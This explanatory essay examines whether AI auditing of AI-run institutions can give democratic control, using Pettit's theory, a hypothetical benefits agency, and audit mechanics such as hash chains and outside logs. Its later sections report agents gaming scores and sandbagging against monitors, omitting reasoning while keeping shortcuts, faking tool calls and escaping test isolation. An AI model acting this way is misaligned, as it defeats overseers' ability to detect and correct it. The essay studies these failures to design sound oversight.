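# Whether AI-assisted oversight can count as democratic control of AI-run institutions

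## What is AI-assisted oversight of an institution run by AI?

AI-assisted oversight is oversight in which people rely on AI tools to read records, find violations or judge evidence. Some audit bodies already work this way. The case is harder when the institution they oversee is also run by AI, meaning that AI agents make or prepare most of its decisions, even if people remain formally in charge. An AI agent is a system that carries out many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. An AI-run institution, which may be a public agency or a company, makes too many decisions for people to read them all. The overseer, such as a parliamentary committee or an audit office, therefore gives much of the reading to its own AI system, the auditing AI. Whether this kind of oversight gives people democratic control is an open question. Control is democratic when citizens share an equal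 and effective influence over the institution that does not depend on the institution's goodwill.

### The chain of delegation

Modern states depend on delegation. A principal is a person or body that hands a task to a delegate but intends to stay in charge of it. Strøm (2000), in *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies*, described parliamentary government as one particular way of organizing such relationships. A 2003 book of the same title by Strøm, Müller and Bergman traces delegation through four stages in 17 West European countries. Voters delegate to members of parliament, parliament delegates to a prime minister and cabinet, the cabinet divides the work among its ministers, and ministers delegate to civil servants. Accountability should run back through the same stages, from civil servants to voters.

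At each link the principal knows less than the delegate, because people delegate to save themselves the work, and the knowledge comes from doing the work. Economists distinguish two resulting problems: adverse selection, where the principal cannot tell before the appointment which candidates are able and honest, and moral hazard, where the principal cannot see how the delegate behaves afterwards. Strøm thought parliamentary government might deal well with adverse selection, but called it a less certain cure for moral hazard and counted a lack of transparency among its weaknesses.

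Monitoring a delegate costs money, but it narrows the gap between the delegate's decisions and those the principal would have made. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) restates the classic account by the economists Jensen and Meckling, who in 1976 divided the cost of delegation into what the principal spends on monitoring, what the delegate spends on assurances, and the loss from the differences that remain. No sensible principal spends enough to eliminate that loss. Democratic control has therefore never required voters or their representatives to see everything, and it would be unfair to start requiring it when AI runs the institution.

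### When AI agents do the agency's work

Replacing civil servants with AI agents does not necessarily reduce the problem, even if software has no wish for a shorter day or a bigger department. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* accepts that an artificial delegate has no interests of its own, but argues that its decisions still diverge from what the principal wants. One cause is that nobody can write an objective down completely, so an AI agent told to resolve support tickets quickly closes them unresolved. Another is that the agent takes in material the principal never sees, such as a vendor's web page, and acts on information the principal would have rejected. The premise that AI agents have no interests is also open to dispute. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points to research on "deceptive alignment", in which a model appears to share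 its makers' aims during evaluation but pursues other goals in use.

Having a person sign off at the end of the process may not help much. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) borrows a distinction from the economists Aghion and Tirole between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and the initiative. An AI system that picks the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers still sign off on the decisions.

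The larger change is in the evidence available for oversight. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's June 2026 talk *Closing the Democratic Loop*, Michiel Bakker, who works on AI at MIT and Google DeepMind, argued that some accountability exists today because important decisions pass through people. Employees can object, leak or testify, investigators can subpoena them, and they leave emails and documents behind. When AI agents take over, the evidence is in traces, the stored records of what an agent received, did and produced. A trace may hold far more detail than an official's memory, but unlike an official, who can come forward unasked, it is useful only if somebody reads it. Bakker proposed automated systems that would read the traces and test them against specific commitments. The proposal was aimed chiefly at the leading AI companies, since they are likely to automate their own work first,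 but the talk then extended it to governments and other companies.

Overseers may have traces of what an AI agent did and still be unable to act on them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined 63 public artifacts from the infrastructure around AI agents and found traces far easier to inspect than any means of undoing an error or contesting a decision. The finding covers only public material, and operators may have controls they do not disclose. Still, it fits what six officials in six German agencies told Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) for *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*. Compliance units in those agencies step in when something happens, such as a new project or a new kind of data, and the agencies do not generally treat oversight as a continuing job after approval. Six interviews in one country are thin evidence about public administration at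 large, but the mismatch they describe is plausible, because an AI agent produces events far faster than a unit that works by one-off approvals can review them.

The gradual disempowerment thesis raises a broader worry than the loss of witnesses. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that institutions have served people partly because they needed people. Citizens steer a state deliberately by voting, but they also influence it without trying, because it needs their taxes, labour and compliance, and it needs soldiers and officials who are capable of refusing an order. Governments that need their citizens less, such as those that live off oil revenue, tend to answer less to them. If AI systems come to supply the labour and much of the tax base, this unintended influence fades, and elections may continue while having less effect on what the state does. Competition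 between firms and between states is enough to cause this, even if no AI system seizes power. The thesis rests on incentives and historical analogy rather than measurement, and Kulveit and colleagues present it as a risk. It limits what any audit could achieve, because an auditing AI might stand in for the official who notices and reports a wrong but cannot restore a government's need for its taxpayers.

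### How far governments had gone by late 2026

The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) reports that 35 of 36 member countries use AI in at least one area of government, most often for internal processes. Only 11 of the 36 audit their systems after deployment, and only 8 have a way for citizens to give feedback or complain. Twelve have used AI to strengthen oversight itself. The data cover 2023 and 2024, before AI agents were much of an issue, and exclude Germany and the United States.

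AI agents are newer. *Governing with agentic AI*, published in September 2026 by an OECD working group of government officials, describes a shift from tools that answer questions to systems that act, with a person setting the goal and the boundaries rather than directing each step. The group, giving its own views and not the OECD's, argued that capabilities were developing faster than the arrangements for governing them. Ukraine already offers one such service. According to the OECD policy database's entry on *Diia.AI* (2026), a user who types a request for an income certificate into a chat receives the document in a personal account. Issuing a certificate is quite different from deciding who qualifies for support, and Parazzoli and Monge (2026), in *We need “semantic” alignment on AI government agents*, complain with some justification that the word "agent" now covers very different things.

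The OECD's *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026) draws on interviews with practitioners at 25 organisations that use AI agents. According to a summary by the Korean developers' forum PyTorchKR, *OECD, 25개 조직 인터뷰로 본 에이전틱 AI 도입 현황* (2026), none of the organisations reported giving its agents unrestricted autonomy, and they commonly required a person's approval for irreversible steps, such as making a payment or deleting data. The interviewers had approached 74 organisations, so cautious ones may be over-represented.

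Estonia has gone furthest in planning for AI agents as a class. In June 2026 its government announced digital identities for them. Aldane's *Estonia set to be first country to create digital identities* describes these as a way for the state to track the decisions that AI systems make. Euronews' *Estonia creates AI ‘ID codes’ to govern autonomous agents* (2026) adds that people and companies could automate work without opening all their data to an AI agent. Ilves (2026), in the personal essay *Built for Delegation*, says that the proposal would not give bots legal rights, as some headlines had suggested. A person would request a machine identity bound to their own, with a visibly different code in a separate register, and attach mandates to it. Estonians already delegate to each other in this way. An accountant, for example, files a company's taxes under her own name, with rights that the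 company has granted and can limit. An overseer could learn from such a code on whose behalf an AI agent acted and within what bounds, but not whether it decided correctly. ABC Color's *Estonia planea crear identificaciones digitales para agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that a government spokesman said in June that much work remained before the first code could be issued.

Elsewhere, overseers lack even a complete list of the AI systems they are meant to oversee. The OECD reports that governments keep only limited internal records of where they use AI, which hinders transparency and governance. New York State keeps an inventory, but Route Fifty's *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026) found that the inventory omits chatbots in at least seven county social services departments. In New South Wales, an audit of ten agencies found that most do not centrally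 track their AI spending, according to IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run*. Only 6 of the 36 countries in the OECD's survey have an open register of the algorithms they use.

### A million claims and twenty staff

None of these accounts describes an agency in which AI agents decide most cases, so this section uses a hypothetical one. It is a benefits agency whose AI agents decide one million claims a year. A parliamentary committee with twenty staff and an auditing AI oversees it.

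Suppose first that the staff read files themselves, without the auditing AI. If each reads ten files a day on 220 working days, together they read 20 × 10 × 220 = 44,000 files a year, or 4.4% of the claims. Ten a day allows about three quarters of an hour per file, which is little time if the file contains the whole trace of an AI agent's work. To read every file, the committee would need about 455 people.

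A random sample of 44,000 files is good enough for measuring common faults but works badly for rare ones. If the AI agents wrongly refuse fifty claimants a year because of some odd combination of circumstances, the staff will see two of those cases on average, quite possibly months apart and at different desks, and each refusal may look reasonable by itself.

Parliaments have long faced this limit, and the committee could not have read a million files when human caseworkers decided them either. But at the same ten files a day, the agency would have employed some 455 caseworkers, who together would have seen every claim. The committee was relying, perhaps without realizing it, on the chance that one of them would notice and report a problem. With AI agents in their place, no person looks at 95.6% of the files. Human approval of each irreversible step, the usual safeguard in the OECD interviews,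 would restore little of that check, because a benefits agency's routine work consists of making irreversible payments. Either the agency rehires its caseworkers to approve the payments, or a few people approve them too fast to judge any of them.

So the staff switch on the auditing AI, which can go through all million traces and pass them a few hundred to examine. Brazil uses a roughly similar system, called Alice, to check government purchasing, though it does not audit AI agents. According to the OECD, Alice analysed nearly 191,000 purchases in 2023 and triggered 203 audits, about one for every 940 purchases, covering contracts worth the equivalent of €4.15 billion. That is impressive reach for a small number of auditors, but the figures do not show how many bad purchases the system missed.

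People disagree about whether the committee in an arrangement like this keeps control. Those who think it does point out that its members decide what the auditing AI looks for, its staff can open any file, and parliament can still remove the minister. Legislatures have also long relied on accountants and lawyers whose work few members could redo. Researchers can examine an AI system's internal workings and monitor its written reasoning, and *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025), which draws lessons from administrative law, suggests that such methods might give a more complete guarantee of legitimacy than anyone gets from human officials, whose minds can't be inspected in this way.

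The rival answer is that the committee now depends on a second machine, which it can check no better than the first. Rost argues that delegation works because the principal can monitor the delegate, assess its performance and take the task back, but a vastly more capable delegate may understand the principal far better than the principal understands it. Rost is writing about a superintelligent authority, which a claims system is not, but part of the analysis already applies to the committee. Checks that are independent when the gap in ability is modest begin to fail together when it is large, because they all depend on the same capacity to oversee. The committee's power to question the minister, have the agency corrected and replace the auditing AI is of little use until somebody knows something has gone wrong, and for nearly all the files the auditing AI would have to show that. Kulveit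 and colleagues anticipate the same difficulty, writing that human review of AI decisions "may depend on yet more AI-driven cognition". If the auditing AI fails to report the fifty wrongful refusals, the committee receives the same clean report it would receive if the agency had made no such mistake.

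## What must overseers be able to do for their control to be democratic?

The committee with the clean report still has all its formal powers. It can summon the minister, and parliament can remove her. Whether these powers amount to democratic control depends on what democratic control requires. Philip Pettit, a political philosopher in the republican tradition, gives one of the most developed answers. Republicans in this sense hold that people are unfree whenever someone else has unchecked power over them, even if that person treats them well.

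### Influence, direction and control

In *Three Conceptions of Democratic Control*, an article from 2008, Pettit separated three things that popular control might mean.

The weakest standard is causal influence, by which the people have control if what they do affects what the government does. Pettit thought this too little. *Theorems and Models in Political Theory* (Ingham 2015) repeats an example from Pettit's later work. Someone waving his hands in the middle of a crossroads influences the traffic but only causes chaos, whereas a police officer doing the same imposes a pattern on it. Even a regular pattern is not enough for control. Pettit's comparison is a thermostat, which keeps a room at a steady temperature but is not in charge of the room, because it has no purposes and somebody else chose the setting. Similarly, if the benefits agency's AI agents learned to refuse fewer claims whenever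 complaints rose, the public would reliably influence the agency without any citizen having decided anything.

Intentional direction requires more, because the people must form a common will, as a single person might, and the government must carry it out. This is probably what most people mean by democracy, but Pettit (2019), in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, gives two reasons against it. First, some citizens will not share the common will, however it is worked out, and a government that simply obeys it has unchecked power over them. Second, the majority may have no coherent will to obey. Suppose three voters consider whether the agency should decide every claim within ten days, whether a person should review every refusal, and whether the agency should do both. The first voter wants both, the second wants only the deadline, and the third wants only the review. Two-to-one majorities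 then favor the deadline and favor the review but oppose having both, so an agency told to follow the majority would have inconsistent instructions.

Pettit himself favours institutional control, which he models on a condominium, a building whose residents own their flats separately and the roof, lifts and stairs together. The owners want different things and need not agree on a plan for the building. To control it, they need an arrangement that every owner can use, with a committee they can elect and replace, common rules about the grounds on which the committee may act, and a right for each owner to challenge what it does.

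The 2019 chapter describes such a committee in more detail. When its members draw up the options, choose a method of deciding and make the decision, they must offer considerations that everyone regards as relevant, even if people weigh them differently, rather than simply bargain for their own side. But if nobody could make the committee decide on such grounds, it would dominate the people it governed even if it always did so, because they would be relying on it to keep behaving well. By the same reasoning, an AI-run agency would not be under democratic control just because it happened to decide every claim correctly.

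### Four conditions on popular influence

In *Democratic control*, a chapter of *On the People's Terms*, Pettit (2012) argues that citizens' influence on government must be individualized, unconditioned and efficacious, and must push the government in a direction they find acceptable.

Influence is individualized when every citizen has a share in it. Elections alone do not secure this, since a minority can lose every one, so Pettit relies on each person's ability to contest decisions. Unconditioned influence does not depend on anyone's goodwill. If the benefits agency could stop supplying traces whenever an audit became awkward, the committee would have influence only as long as the agency allowed it. To guard against such dependence, Pettit relies on citizens being disposed to resist.

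Citizens' influence is efficacious when it is strong enough to constrain what the government does, but it is hard to say how strong that is. Pettit (2019) starts from an example in which you give a friend your passport and tell them to return it only at a week's notice. If you ask for it on an impulse and the friend refuses, the friend is interfering with you, but on your terms. A citizen cannot expect private terms like these from a state that has to deal with everybody, but she can have an equal share in setting the common ones. Influence is efficacious enough if citizens can regard an unwelcome decision, such as a new zoning rule that lowers the value of their houses, as tough luck and have no reason to resent it as the act of a hostile or indifferent power. This test leaves officials some discretion, and Pettit calls it "not impossibly demanding" in *Democracy what why how* (2025).

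The fifty claimants wrongly refused each year are an awkward case for it. Nobody wished them harm, and a software fault looks much like bad luck. But an agency that has no reliable way to find such faults, and makes no effort to develop one, is indifferent to the people they affect, and the claimants could reasonably resent that indifference.

The last condition, an acceptable direction, is the most disputed. Pettit means a direction that people are actually disposed to accept, leaving aside those who insist on special treatment. Ingham replies that a diverse society may have no such direction, and that Pettit's model of democracy ensures only that policy violates no norm that everybody accepts. A policy can meet that standard even if every citizen rejects it, each for a different reason.

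Ingham also shows that, under the weaker version, the government can respond perversely when a citizen changes her mind. Suppose there are two citizens and three possible policies, x, y and z. Both citizens accept a norm that permits x and y, and the second also accepts one that permits only y. The government likes z best, then x, then y. Since the shared norm rules out z, the government picks x, which the second citizen rejects. She then drops both norms and adopts one that permits only x, so she now approves of the government's choice. But the two citizens no longer share any norm that rules out z, so the government switches to z, which she still rejects. Ingham proves more generally that popular control as Pettit models it implies either that the government sometimes responds perversely or that one citizen's norms fix policy as a dictator's would.

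The result weakens the idea of an audit less than it weakens the philosophical ideal, because auditors compare conduct with norms that somebody has already adopted. They can find that the agency broke its rules without having to show that every citizen likes those rules. But the result does limit what we can require of the standards. Citizens can have an equal part in setting them without all being content with them.

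### Accountability, and acting in time

Pettit's conditions describe a whole political system. The Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship that is easier to look for in a particular agency. It holds between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor has to inform the forum about its conduct and justify it, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens includes the possibility of consequences in the definition because without it the actor is only providing information. The consequences may be informal, like bad publicity, and a body other than the forum may impose them. Transparency alone is not enough for accountability. If the benefits agency published all million traces on its website, with names removed,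 it would be very transparent, but it would not be accountable until a particular body examined them and could demand an explanation.

Accountability in this sense mostly applies after the fact. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) adds a time limit. It defines control as the real ability of identifiable people and bodies to detect a serious problem, dispute the decision behind it, and stop or limit the action while that can still change the outcome. They must also answer for failing to use this ability when they should have. The power to warn or to publish a report is not enough. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, which may influence their practical proposals, but the definition does not depend on those proposals.

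Two cases show why overseers must be able to detect a problem and also have the authority and time to act on it. In May 2026, engineers at OpenAI saw some unauthorized network traffic from AI agents in the company's internal tests, but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. The Swiss financial supervisor, by contrast, had expressed concerns about Credit Suisse for years and had broad powers over the bank. It used many of those powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

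Overseers do not have to stop anything directly. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, use "control" only for operational measures that people take to prevent failures, either before a system runs or while it is running. They use "oversight" for work done afterwards, or at the level of policy and governance, to find failures, have them corrected or create incentives to avoid them. A monitor that alerts someone to an anomaly is a form of oversight, but it prevents harm only if that person can then intervene.

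In these terms a parliamentary committee never controls an agency's software, and it would be odd to want it to. Democratic control belongs to the larger arrangement, in which the overseers' findings must reach somebody who can change or halt the system and who has to respond. How fast this must happen depends on the decision. The agency can correct a wrongly refused claim by paying later, with interest, but that is not enough if the claimant has lost her home in the meantime. If the harm is irreversible, Rosenbacke and colleagues argue, the constraint has to be in place beforehand.

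### Five tests

These accounts overlap enough to yield five tests for any arrangement that claims to keep an institution under democratic control.

1. The public sets the standard. Citizens, or representatives whom they can replace, decide what the institution must do and what counts as a violation. This is the modest form of Pettit's acceptable direction. An agency that wrote its own definition of a wrongful refusal would fail.
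2. Violations are found. Bovens's forum cannot ask about conduct it has never heard of, and Rosenbacke and colleagues put detection first. The test covers rare faults, such as the fifty refusals, as well as common ones.
3. The means of finding violations do not depend on the overseen body. This applies Pettit's unconditioned influence to evidence and tools. The institution must not be able to choose what the overseers see, or to weaken their instruments.
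4. Overseers can act in time. They, or somebody who must respond to them, can impose consequences and can change or stop the conduct while it still matters. Efficacy requires this, and so do Bovens's consequences.
5. Citizens can contest on equal terms. A person whom a decision harms can challenge it and get an answer, whether or not she is rich, well connected or in the majority. This is what Pettit means by individualized influence.

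An arrangement can pass each test more or less fully, just as legitimacy, according to Pettit, comes in degrees. But passing one test does not make up for failing another. Overseers who can act quickly still cannot correct a fault they do not know about, and an auditor who perfectly enforces a standard the agency wrote for itself is serving the agency. None of the five tests requires citizens to understand the reasons behind each decision, though one might demand that too.

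### How a human audit office does on these tests

Before applying the tests to machines, it is fair to apply them to an institution that most people regard as a normal part of democracy, the United Kingdom's National Audit Office. It audits the accounts of government departments and examines whether they spend public money well. Its head, the Comptroller and Auditor General, is an officer of the House of Commons.

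Section 6 of the *National Audit Act 1983* lets the auditor general examine the economy, efficiency and effectiveness with which a department has used its resources, but not question the merits of its policy objectives, which elected politicians set. The National Audit Office's *The Comptroller and Auditor General powers* (2016) describes this limit as vital to the office's independence. This limit fits the first test well, but it also means that if Parliament approved a cruel benefit rule, the office could report that the department applied the rule wastefully, but not that the rule itself was cruel.

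The National Audit Office has a mixed record on finding violations. The auditor general decides whether, when and how many value-for-money examinations to carry out, and these miss much of what departments do in a given year. The office put the financial benefit of its work in 2025 at £2.6 billion (*Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26*, 2026). This is good evidence that it finds problems worth finding, but doesn't show what share of problems it finds.

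Audit offices are strongest on independence because they have long worked at it. INTOSAI's *Lima Declaration of Guidelines on Auditing Precepts*, which the international association of national audit offices adopted in 1977, holds that auditors can do their work only if they are independent of the body they audit and protected from outside influence. The UN General Assembly endorsed the principle in a 2011 resolution (INTOSAI, 2013). In Britain, the auditor general serves a single ten-year term, which only an address from both Houses of Parliament can end early, according to the reference entry *National Audit Office*. Yet the Lima Declaration also states that no state institution can be absolutely independent, because all of them belong to the state. The auditors have a legal right of access to documents and staff, but the department they audit wrote the documents and employs the staff.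 The office therefore meets the third test for its own position and tools, but only partly for its evidence.

Oversight through audit offices is weaker when it comes to acting in time. Bovens observes that many audit offices can expose waste and suggest improvements but usually cannot enforce them, and leave that to parliament. The National Audit Office's *Who we are* explains that Britain's Public Accounts Committee uses the office's reports to hold evidence sessions. A hostile session can be very uncomfortable for a senior official, but it generally happens after the money has been spent.

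The auditor general's office does least for the individual citizen. She can read its reports but cannot require an examination, because the auditor general decides which ones to carry out. To contest a decision about herself, she has to go to a court, an ombudsman, her member of parliament or the press. She also cannot check the audit, since most voters could not redo a department's accounts even with the files.

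Democracies already depend on experts whose work most voters cannot verify, and few people conclude from this that voters have lost control. Pettit's account allows for this dependence. The 2019 chapter lists independent auditing, elections, courts, the media and protest among the institutions that could keep a government under control. Pettit (2024) adds that citizens may exercise control at arm's length or on standby, stepping in only when something seems wrong.

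The comparison partly supports AI-assisted oversight. It would be unreasonable to reject an auditing AI merely because voters cannot follow its work. But the audit office's gaps are tolerable because other bodies cover them and have their own ways of learning that something is wrong. A journalist can find a scandal that the auditors missed, and a court can hear a claimant whose file no auditor opened. The five tests therefore apply to all of an institution's overseers taken together. If the court, the journalist and the committee all relied on the same auditing AI, each would be much less likely than now to catch what the others missed.

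### A less demanding account of control

Some theorists would ask less of overseers. Ingham (2015), in *Popular Rule in Schumpeter's Democracy*, proposes that the people control a policy if the government would enact it were that their collective will. In his example, an autocrat can dismiss the head of the central bank, so the banker adopts whatever monetary policy he thinks the autocrat wants. The autocrat controls monetary policy even if he finds it dull and has no opinion about it, because the banker would follow any opinion the autocrat formed. In the same way, citizens who are indifferent or ignorant can have control, provided they are capable of forming a will.

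On this account, the fifth test would matter much less, since Ingham allows the collective will to be that of the majority. The second test would have a different role. Ingham imagines an adviser who can persuade an autocrat of anything about a policy's effect on unemployment. The autocrat still controls the policy, since it takes effect only if he wants it to, but he may have lost control over unemployment, which was why he cared about the policy. Ingham comments that "poorly exercised control is, trivially, still control". If an auditing AI misled a committee about wrongful refusals, the committee could likewise still have the agency's rules changed whenever it liked, but it could not ensure that eligible people were paid.

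According to Ingham, however, if the adviser could make the autocrat want any policy at all, the adviser would be the real ruler. Ingham expects competition to prevent this in a democracy, because a rival party gains by opposing policies that lack independent support. An auditing AI that supplied everything a committee knew about an agency would face no such rival unless somebody provided one.

Ingham and Pettit differ most over an agency that obeys the public without anyone making it. Ingham's definition allows any mechanism that makes policy follow the people's will, and fear of dismissal is only one. An AI-run agency built to do reliably what the public wanted could therefore count as under popular control, even with no auditor. For Pettit it could not, because citizens would be depending on the agency's good disposition. The disagreement matters less in practice than it might seem, because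 without some way to check the agency, citizens might well have control on Ingham's account but could not find out whether they did.

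## How would an AI audit of an institution work, step by step?

In the Cooperative AI Foundation talk, Bakker proposed automated systems that would test an institution's traces against its commitments, issue signed verdicts, and escalate serious violations to people, all without exposing private data. The proposal is an architecture, not a working system, but engineers have built or specified several of its parts, mostly for software companies.

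Under this plan, an audit of the benefits agency would have five stages. Somebody turns a law or a promise into a test, a recorder collects the traces, the auditing AI reads them, that AI issues a verdict, and serious findings go to people.

### Turning a promise into a test

Suppose the law forbids the agency to refuse a claim without giving a reason that the claimant can answer. Nobody could audit compliance with that rule as written. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, lists what an auditor must specify before looking at any record: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle the matter and who writes each one, and the rule for reaching a verdict. Zhao adapts this from professional assurance, where accountants check for suitable criteria and obtainable evidence before accepting an engagement.

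The audit could cover all refusals in one calendar year, but it isn't always clear what counts as a refusal. For example, an AI agent might ask a claimant for a document, hear nothing for two weeks and close the file. An agency that would rather not count such cases as refusals can label them as withdrawn, which keeps them out of the audit.

Part of the test only compares recorded fields. Software can check that every refusal has a letter, that the letter cites a condition of entitlement, and that it went out while the claimant still had time to appeal. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, a design from the software company JFrog, note that an ordinary rules engine can settle questions of this kind but not whether a piece of work satisfies a requirement written in prose. Whether a claimant can answer a reason is a question of the harder kind. Imagine three refusal letters:

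- "Your claim does not meet the conditions of the scheme."
- "Our records show that you had savings of €17,200 on 3 March. The limit is €16,000. If this is wrong, send us a bank statement by 30 April."
- "Your claim resembles claims that later proved to be inaccurate."

Each letter contains a reason, so a test that only checked for a filled-in field would pass them all. The claimant can dispute a definite claim in the letter about savings, but nothing in the one about "conditions". The letter about resemblance is more difficult to judge because it may be true and is more specific than a bare refusal, yet it is hard to see what she could send in reply.

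Whether the resemblance letter passes the test is a political choice. If it fails, the agency must find a concrete fact behind every suspicion, which costs money and delays other claims, and it may have to tell a fraudster which detail gave him away. If it passes, some honest people will receive refusals they can do nothing about. Engineers can't determine which reading of the test is correct, because the two readings divide the burden differently between taxpayers and claimants. Whether the letter has to make sense to someone who struggles with official prose is a similar choice.

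Parliament, or a minister whose regulations parliament can reject, should make these choices. The agency has an interest in the lenient reading, and the company that supplies the auditing AI has no mandate to choose. Yet the supplier will choose if nobody else does, because the software needs a definition. Tech Policy Press's *Where is accountability when governments deploy AI* describes a similar problem with the systems that governments oversee. Residents complain to elected officials, but the priorities they object to were set when the systems were designed.

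Members of parliament could define the test without writing code. They could rule on a few dozen sample letters, including difficult ones, and publish the rulings as the version of the test in force. Citizens could take part earlier. Bakker points to existing tools that help groups turn shared views into policies or commitments, including Polis, which maps opinion in large groups, and the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements a group might endorse. In Bakker's view, there is not yet a scalable way to check whether institutions keep those commitments.

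### Collecting traces that can serve as evidence

A trace is good evidence if it is complete, if nobody can alter it later without detection, and if the audited agent does not control the recorder. Detecting alterations is the easiest of these to arrange, usually with a hash chain.

A hash function turns a record of any length into a short string of characters, which works as a fingerprint. Changing a single digit in the record produces a quite different fingerprint. In a hash chain, the recorder computes each fingerprint from the new entry together with the previous fingerprint:

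h(n) = H(entry n, h(n − 1))

Here H is the hash function and h(n) is the fingerprint of the nth entry. Suppose the agency later rewrites entry 500 to insert a reason that its AI agent never gave. The fingerprint of entry 500 changes, so it no longer matches the one stored with entry 501. The agency can update entry 501 to match, but that changes the fingerprint of entry 501, so entry 502 must be updated too, and so on to the end of the log. A computer can redo the whole chain quickly, so the method protects little unless somebody outside the agency holds a copy of a recent fingerprint. If the committee receives the latest fingerprint every evening, the agency cannot rewrite anything from before that evening without creating a mismatch with the committee's copy.

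Keeping such a log would take little computing time. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) presents a prototype that records AI agents' actions in a related structure, a Merkle tree, at about 400 actions a second. If the benefits agency's AI agents took fifty steps on each of a million claims in a year, the prototype could log the year's work in about 35 hours. But it does not protect against a person with full administrative control of the machine, who would probably work for the agency. That person could stop the recorder, edit the stored data and rebuild the tree.

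Completeness is harder, because a hash chain protects only the entries made in it. In a teaching example by Zhao, a firm's AI agent keeps a signed and chained log that passes verification but lists three emails, while the firm's mail gateway shows four. Zhao also proves that signing cannot solve this. Suppose two agencies have identical logs. One gave a proper reason for every refusal, while the other refused one more claimant without a reason and left that refusal out of the log. An auditor that sees only the logs must reach the same verdict on both, so it can never safely clear either.

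The usual arrangement has this weakness. *Hearsay* (2026) examined sixteen frameworks for running AI agents and found that in every one, the software that drives the agent alone writes the record. The best of the AI models and people who read such records noticed only half of the alterations the researchers had made. Zhao cites a more direct test from the same project, with 28 planted omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the software's own log detected none, while a log kept outside that software detected all 28.

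The audit therefore needs records kept by somebody else, and for a benefits agency there are plenty. Suppose claims arrive through a web portal that another department runs, and the treasury makes the payments. If the portal shows one million claims past their deadline and the treasury paid 850,000 of them, the agency's log should contain 150,000 refusals. If it contains 149,700, the auditor has 300 cases to ask about, which may be files that the agency labelled as withdrawn. One outside record would not be enough, because an outside service has records only of its own dealings with the agent, as Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Visibility into AI Agents*, an early case for logging what AI agents do. The treasury never sees a refusal letter, for example, but the claimant does and may well keep it.

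A record may also be authentic but incomplete. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) describes a company that fingerprinted public web pages with an instrument that stopped reading at 8,388,608 bytes. The instrument returned exactly that amount for 74 addresses, so those fingerprints were correct but may have covered only the start of the content. Ghanem and Al-Bander want every important record to state whether the observation finished, what population it came from and what it excludes. An auditing AI that read only the first part of a long case file would need to disclose the same things.

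The law does not yet settle which records an agency must keep for an audit like this. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, and will apply from December 2027 to listed uses, including decisions on public benefits. But as Zhao notes, Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* reviewed 63 papers, manuals and other public artifacts and found a wide gap between recording and remedy. Of these, 37 clearly described traces, but only 4 clearly described validation by something independent of the agent, 2 a means of recovery, and 1 a way to contest an action. That last one covered contestable AI in general, not a system that runs agents. The contrast depends partly on a strict standard, since another 28 to 38 artifacts partly described each of the last three functions, and a single person did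 the coding. Still, someone building the benefits audit would find detailed instructions for its second stage and much vaguer ones for an independent check or a remedy.

### Reading the traces

Audit bodies already use AI to read documents, as Brazil does with Alice. Ghanem and Al-Bander report that some assurance teams now use AI agents to test controls continuously, checking all records instead of samples. Neither example shows how accurately the AI reads.

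Tests in which researchers already had labels for the misconduct provide better evidence on accuracy. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, assembled 10,919 traces of AI agents working on software and research problems. Some of the agents had gamed their scoring or deliberately underperformed. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best AI monitors caught 80% to 90% of the runs with misconduct.

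Suppose the auditing AI did equally well on the agency's 150,000 refusals, fifty of which were wrongful. It would catch 40 to 45 of the fifty and also flag about 7,500 sound decisions. The committee's twenty staff, each reading ten files a day, could review all the flagged files in under two months. If they read the same number of refusals at random, they would find only two or three of the fifty. With the AI's flags, they would still read well over 150 sound refusals for each wrongful one. Six checks with the same false-alarm rate would take up the whole working year, so that rate limits how many promises the committee can audit. METR's monitors reviewed software tasks, and some of the agents had instructions to misbehave, so a benefits audit might do better or worse.

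METR also found that detecting deliberate underperformance depends heavily on access to the agent's written reasoning. Detection is therefore harder if the reasoning leaves out what matters. The benefits agency could cause such omissions without intending to deceive anyone, by training its AI agents not to write the kinds of reasoning the auditing AI had objected to. The agents might then stop mentioning a shortcut but keep taking it.

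A hash chain would not help, because it preserves the reasoning as the agent wrote it. An auditor that counted admitted shortcuts would report an improvement. The record of an agent's actions can also mislead. Kainan and Hershman cite an independent review of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped the isolation of an internal test. The review found faked calls to software tools in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

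Auditors can partly check an AI agent's written reasoning against outside records of what it did. If a letter cites savings of €17,200, the savings register's log will show whether the agent looked up that claimant. If it didn't, it probably took the figure from somewhere else, however careful its reasoning appears. This check misses shortcuts that leave no trace in outside records. For example, if the agent looks up the right figure but applies the wrong rule to it, the register's log will look normal.

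### Issuing a verdict

Zhao allows three verdicts on a promise that every action met a policy. The promise is contradicted if the records establish even one violation. It is supported only if each action conforms and the auditor has evidence that the records capture every relevant action. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

Among 150,000 refusals there will almost certainly be at least one bad letter, so the verdict on the reasons rule would be "contradicted" every year, and the committee would learn little from it. Counts are more useful. Suppose the audit finds that 148,900 refusals had an answerable reason, 800 did not, and 300 have no surviving letter. Whether 800 is tolerable depends on what accountants call materiality, the size at which an error starts to matter. Zhao leaves this aside, and parliament would have to set it for the agency, along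 with the definition of an answerable reason.

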